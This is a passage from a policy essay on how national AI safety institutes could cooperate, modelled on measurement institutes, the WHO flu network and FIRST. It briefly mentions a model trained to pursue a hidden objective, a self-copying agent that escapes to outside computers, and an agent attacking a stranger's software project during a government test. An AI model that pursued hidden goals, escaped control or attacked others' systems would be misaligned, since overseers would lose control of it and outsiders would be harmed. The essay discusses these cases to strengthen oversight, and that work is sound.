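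Planting a flaw in a model for evaluators to find is a promising exercise because the organizer knows the right answer. Anthropic tried this in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. AI institutes could run a similar exercise to learn which of them can find a hidden problem and how much access they need.

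The other objects have no such answer key, so the institutes would need another reference value. A median is sensible for a weight but can mislead for an AI model's abilities. On the 2024 reading test, for example, it would have made the American score look 5.2 points too high, although the Americans had just elicited more of the model's ability. For tests of dangerous abilities, the highest score that another institute can reproduce would be a better reference. Where no reference value makes sense, the measurement institutes publish only the differences between pairs of laboratories' results, an approach that would also suit AI well.

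Even if the institutes agreed on a score, they would still have to establish what it measures. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) points out that qualities such as capability and alignment have no settled definitions, and that testers have to infer them from indirect signs, much as psychologists infer intelligence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that AI risk measurements generally lacked standardization, repeatability and precision. Laboratories that compare kilogram measurements are measuring the same quantity that a shop weighs out, whereas a score on hacking puzzles does not directly measure the danger to a hospital.

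Comparisons are also slow and expensive. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) counted almost 1,400 of them and called the arrangement a great success, but noted that it takes significant resources. Results normally arrive in time for a committee's next meeting, usually three years later. AI institutes could move much faster because files don't have to clear customs. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from Britain's measurement institute, NPL, concedes that such institutes' emphasis on rigor can make rapid work difficult and that continuous checks on AI products are probably a job for others.

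Different bodies already handle measurement and enforcement for ordinary goods. A measurement institute can certify that a reference weight is accurate, while inspectors with legal powers visit shops to catch grocers who cheat. Even if AI institutes became excellent at measurement, somebody else would still have to act on the results, and in most member countries nobody has the power to do so.

### Flu laboratories and fixed dates

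Unlike measurement institutes, which choose objects that hardly change, the WHO's flu network, which dates from 1952, has to study a virus that keeps changing. National flu centers in more than 120 countries collect samples from patients and send some to a few larger laboratories, in cities such as Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing. Scientists there check whether the virus has changed enough to escape the current vaccine.

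In one common method, scientists infect a ferret with the vaccine strain, take serum from its blood and dilute the serum in steps to see when it stops blocking a virus. If the serum blocks the vaccine strain at a dilution of 1 in 1,280 but a new virus only at 1 in 160, it is eight times less effective against the new virus. Laboratories usually treat an eightfold gap as a real change.

Experts meet every February and September to recommend strains for the next vaccines, whether or not the evidence is complete, because manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccines. Sometimes the virus changes after the experts have chosen. In late March 2014, American laboratories first detected a new variant, after the experts had chosen strains in February for the northern winter. The variant was common by that winter, which helps explain why the vaccine worked badly that season.

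AI institutes could also publish joint assessments of the most widely used models on fixed dates. Two a year would be too few in a year when Google replaced a model in its app after seven weeks, but four might be manageable. Kenya could report new scams in Kiswahili, Japan could report safeguards that fail in Japanese, and the better-equipped institutes could run a common set of tests. Fixed dates would also make the work less political, because nobody would have to decide that one company's model deserved a special warning.

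The network could do this for public models without any new law, but not for unreleased ones. A flu center gets samples from patients in its own country's hospitals, while an institute gets an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it. Adan and colleagues found the same limit in their review of 12 African evaluation projects. None of the projects documented access to a model before its release, so their evidence arrived after the developer had decided to release it.

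### Indonesia keeps its samples

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. Its officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. They complained that poor countries supplied viruses for free while companies in rich countries turned them into vaccines that poor countries couldn't afford, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.) The officials also argued that withholding the samples didn't violate the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks.

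In February 2007 Indonesia agreed in a joint statement with the WHO to resume sharing virus samples, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). CIDRAP reported that in May, 17 developing countries proposed a resolution at the WHO's annual assembly calling for affordable access to vaccines and a fair share of the benefits. Yet Indonesia sent only three specimens between May and early August, and those that reached a laboratory in Japan in May contained no live virus, according to WATTAgNet (2007). A WHO official, David Heymann, accused the country of endangering the whole world (CIDRAP's *WHO* (2007)). Indonesia's health minister told Butler (*Q&A*, 2007) that the network was "obviously unfair and opaque". Indonesia began sending samples again in February 2008, according to Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists*.

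Both sides had a point. Without samples, scientists could have missed a change that let the virus spread easily between people. But the WHO couldn't force Indonesia to share them, and withholding them was the only way Indonesia could make rich countries negotiate.

In 2011, after four years of talks, WHO members adopted a new framework for flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that benefit from the network now pay about half its running costs. Their contributions were initially about $28 million a year. Vaccine companies that receive its viruses sign contracts promising benefits in return, such as a share of their vaccine production in a pandemic. The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts are binding. Nobody knows how well they will hold when governments want the first doses for their own citizens.

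The AI network has a milder version of the same imbalance. In the last two joint exercises, Kenya reviewed responses and wrote new tasks, but the organizers built the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", in which African participants contribute labor or data while outsiders control the resources.

That label seems harsh, because the exercises' reports credit Kenyan staff as coauthors and the results are public. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, and nobody sold Kenya's work back to it. But Kenya could reasonably ask what it will receive if its test questions help a developer make a better product. It also has much less leverage than Indonesia, which was the only source of its viruses, because other members could hire Kiswahili speakers.

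The United States is the member with that kind of leverage. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to make the UK institute wait for new models, it withheld something Britain couldn't get elsewhere. Contracts could help here too, since a developer that signs an agreement with one institute could promise in it to give certain results to the others. That wouldn't protect the partners from an export order, but they would no longer have to ask for permission each time.

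### Emergency teams and their secrets

Computer emergency teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990. The US government had funded the first of these teams, at Carnegie Mellon University, after a graduate student released a program in November 1988 that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. Administrators had no agreed place to call for help. FIRST's members have included government teams and rival companies such as Google, Apple and Alibaba (TechNode, 2019). They share intelligence so that they can isolate attacks and fix weaknesses quickly (China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*).

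FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a simple set of labels that show how widely recipients may share information. The last column gives examples of how AI institutes might use them.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use by AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people the sender addresses | Early results for an unreleased model |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it | A working jailbreak |
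| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it | A warning to power companies about a model's hacking ability |
| Green | The wider professional community | How to recognize a misbehaving agent |
| Clear | Anyone | Testing software |

The AI network could adopt these labels at its next meeting. They would give members a routine for sharing with trusted bodies, which the Canadian institute recommends. But if a recipient breaks its promise to follow a label, the sender can do little except stop sharing. The labels also don't override the secrecy laws that bind the US center's staff.

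Emergency teams can also put pressure on companies. When the Carnegie Mellon team learns of a software flaw, it tells the manufacturer and normally publishes the flaw 45 days later, whether or not the manufacturer has fixed it. An AI institute could set a similar deadline for flaws in public models, but it would have more to lose. Security researchers can usually get the next version of a program without the manufacturer's help, whereas an institute that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model before release.

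Politics has disrupted this kind of sharing too. In September 2019, FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei after lawyers advised it about new American export rules, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, said everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions on people who respond to attacks. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members. These decisions could leave ordinary users less safe, since the people who protect their equipment hear about threats later.

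FIRST is registered in the United States, so it had to account for American export rules wherever its members were. Moving the AI network's secretariat to Geneva or Nairobi wouldn't avoid this problem, because most of the developers would still be American. The network could at least ask governments in advance to exempt safety warnings from export controls. That exemption might be easier to get than one for the models themselves.

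Computer emergency teams can warn people about a flaw, but they can't make anyone act on the warning. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, and Britain's health service told hospitals to install it. That May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The attackers had built on a tool stolen from the NSA, which had reportedly known about the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after the theft. The emergency teams had no power to make hospitals install the fix or to make the NSA disclose the flaw sooner.

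### Should the institutes prepare for emergencies instead?

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. A company may have clear rules about when to withhold a model. But if an AI agent escapes and attacks computers in several countries, its developer, the cloud companies and the governments concerned may be discussing their plans for the first time.

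Mengesha explains the gap with economics. Each company pays for its own preparation, but everyone benefits from it, so each company does too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments where players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster, cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much would be enough, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate.

The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. Independent experts would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, power companies and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. For example, a cloud company might plan to shut down an agent's servers at once, while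 investigators planned to use those servers to trace it.

This would suit the AI network in some ways better than shared tests. Members can agree on whom to call without agreeing on a score, and a contact list stays useful when a new model appears. The UK institute's July incident would make a good first scenario. Members would need to decide whether the institute should first call the project's maintainer, the institute's foreign partners or the website that hosts the code if an agent attacks a stranger's software project during a government test.

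Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination a lot, without legal commitments. That is plausible for contact lists and exercises, but less so for the plans themselves, because a company could file a vague plan and ignore it in a crisis. The proposal therefore includes financial bonds that companies would lose if they failed to act, and better access to public contracts for those that plan well. The AI network can offer neither incentive, so national governments would have to.

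Emergency planning could not replace testing either, because responders need to know which model they are dealing with and what it can do. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, and European and American authorities demanded action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released to fix the problem. Mengesha also accepts that prevention remains the better investment against risks to humanity's survival, but argues that the next dollar or hour may do more good in preparation because so few people are working on it.

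### Who checks the private testers?

Most of the people who test AI models don't work for governments, so an international system would also need a way to decide which private evaluators to trust. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards before assigning them to developers. The federation wants Congress to create this body partly because recent Supreme Court rulings have limited the independence of federal agencies. The argument is that if a president can more easily control the agency that tests models, there is more reason for outside auditors to do the testing under government oversight.

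The proposal covers one country, but accreditation can cross borders. The 1999 arrangement between measurement institutes exists partly to help accreditation bodies and regulators decide when to accept a test certificate from a laboratory in another country, since the certificate's reliability depends on the measurements behind it. If several members of the AI network set up clearinghouses, they could recognize one another's accredited evaluators. A developer in Canada could then commission one audit and show it to officials in London and Seoul.

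For that to work, accreditation would have to measure skill as well as independence, because an auditor with no ties to a developer can still miss a serious flaw. The clearinghouse could give each applicant a model with a planted problem and accredit only the applicants that found it, using new problems each time so that applicants couldn't learn the answers in advance. The AI network could design these exams even if it never gained legal power. National law would still have to deal with developers that refused an audit or released a model after failing one.
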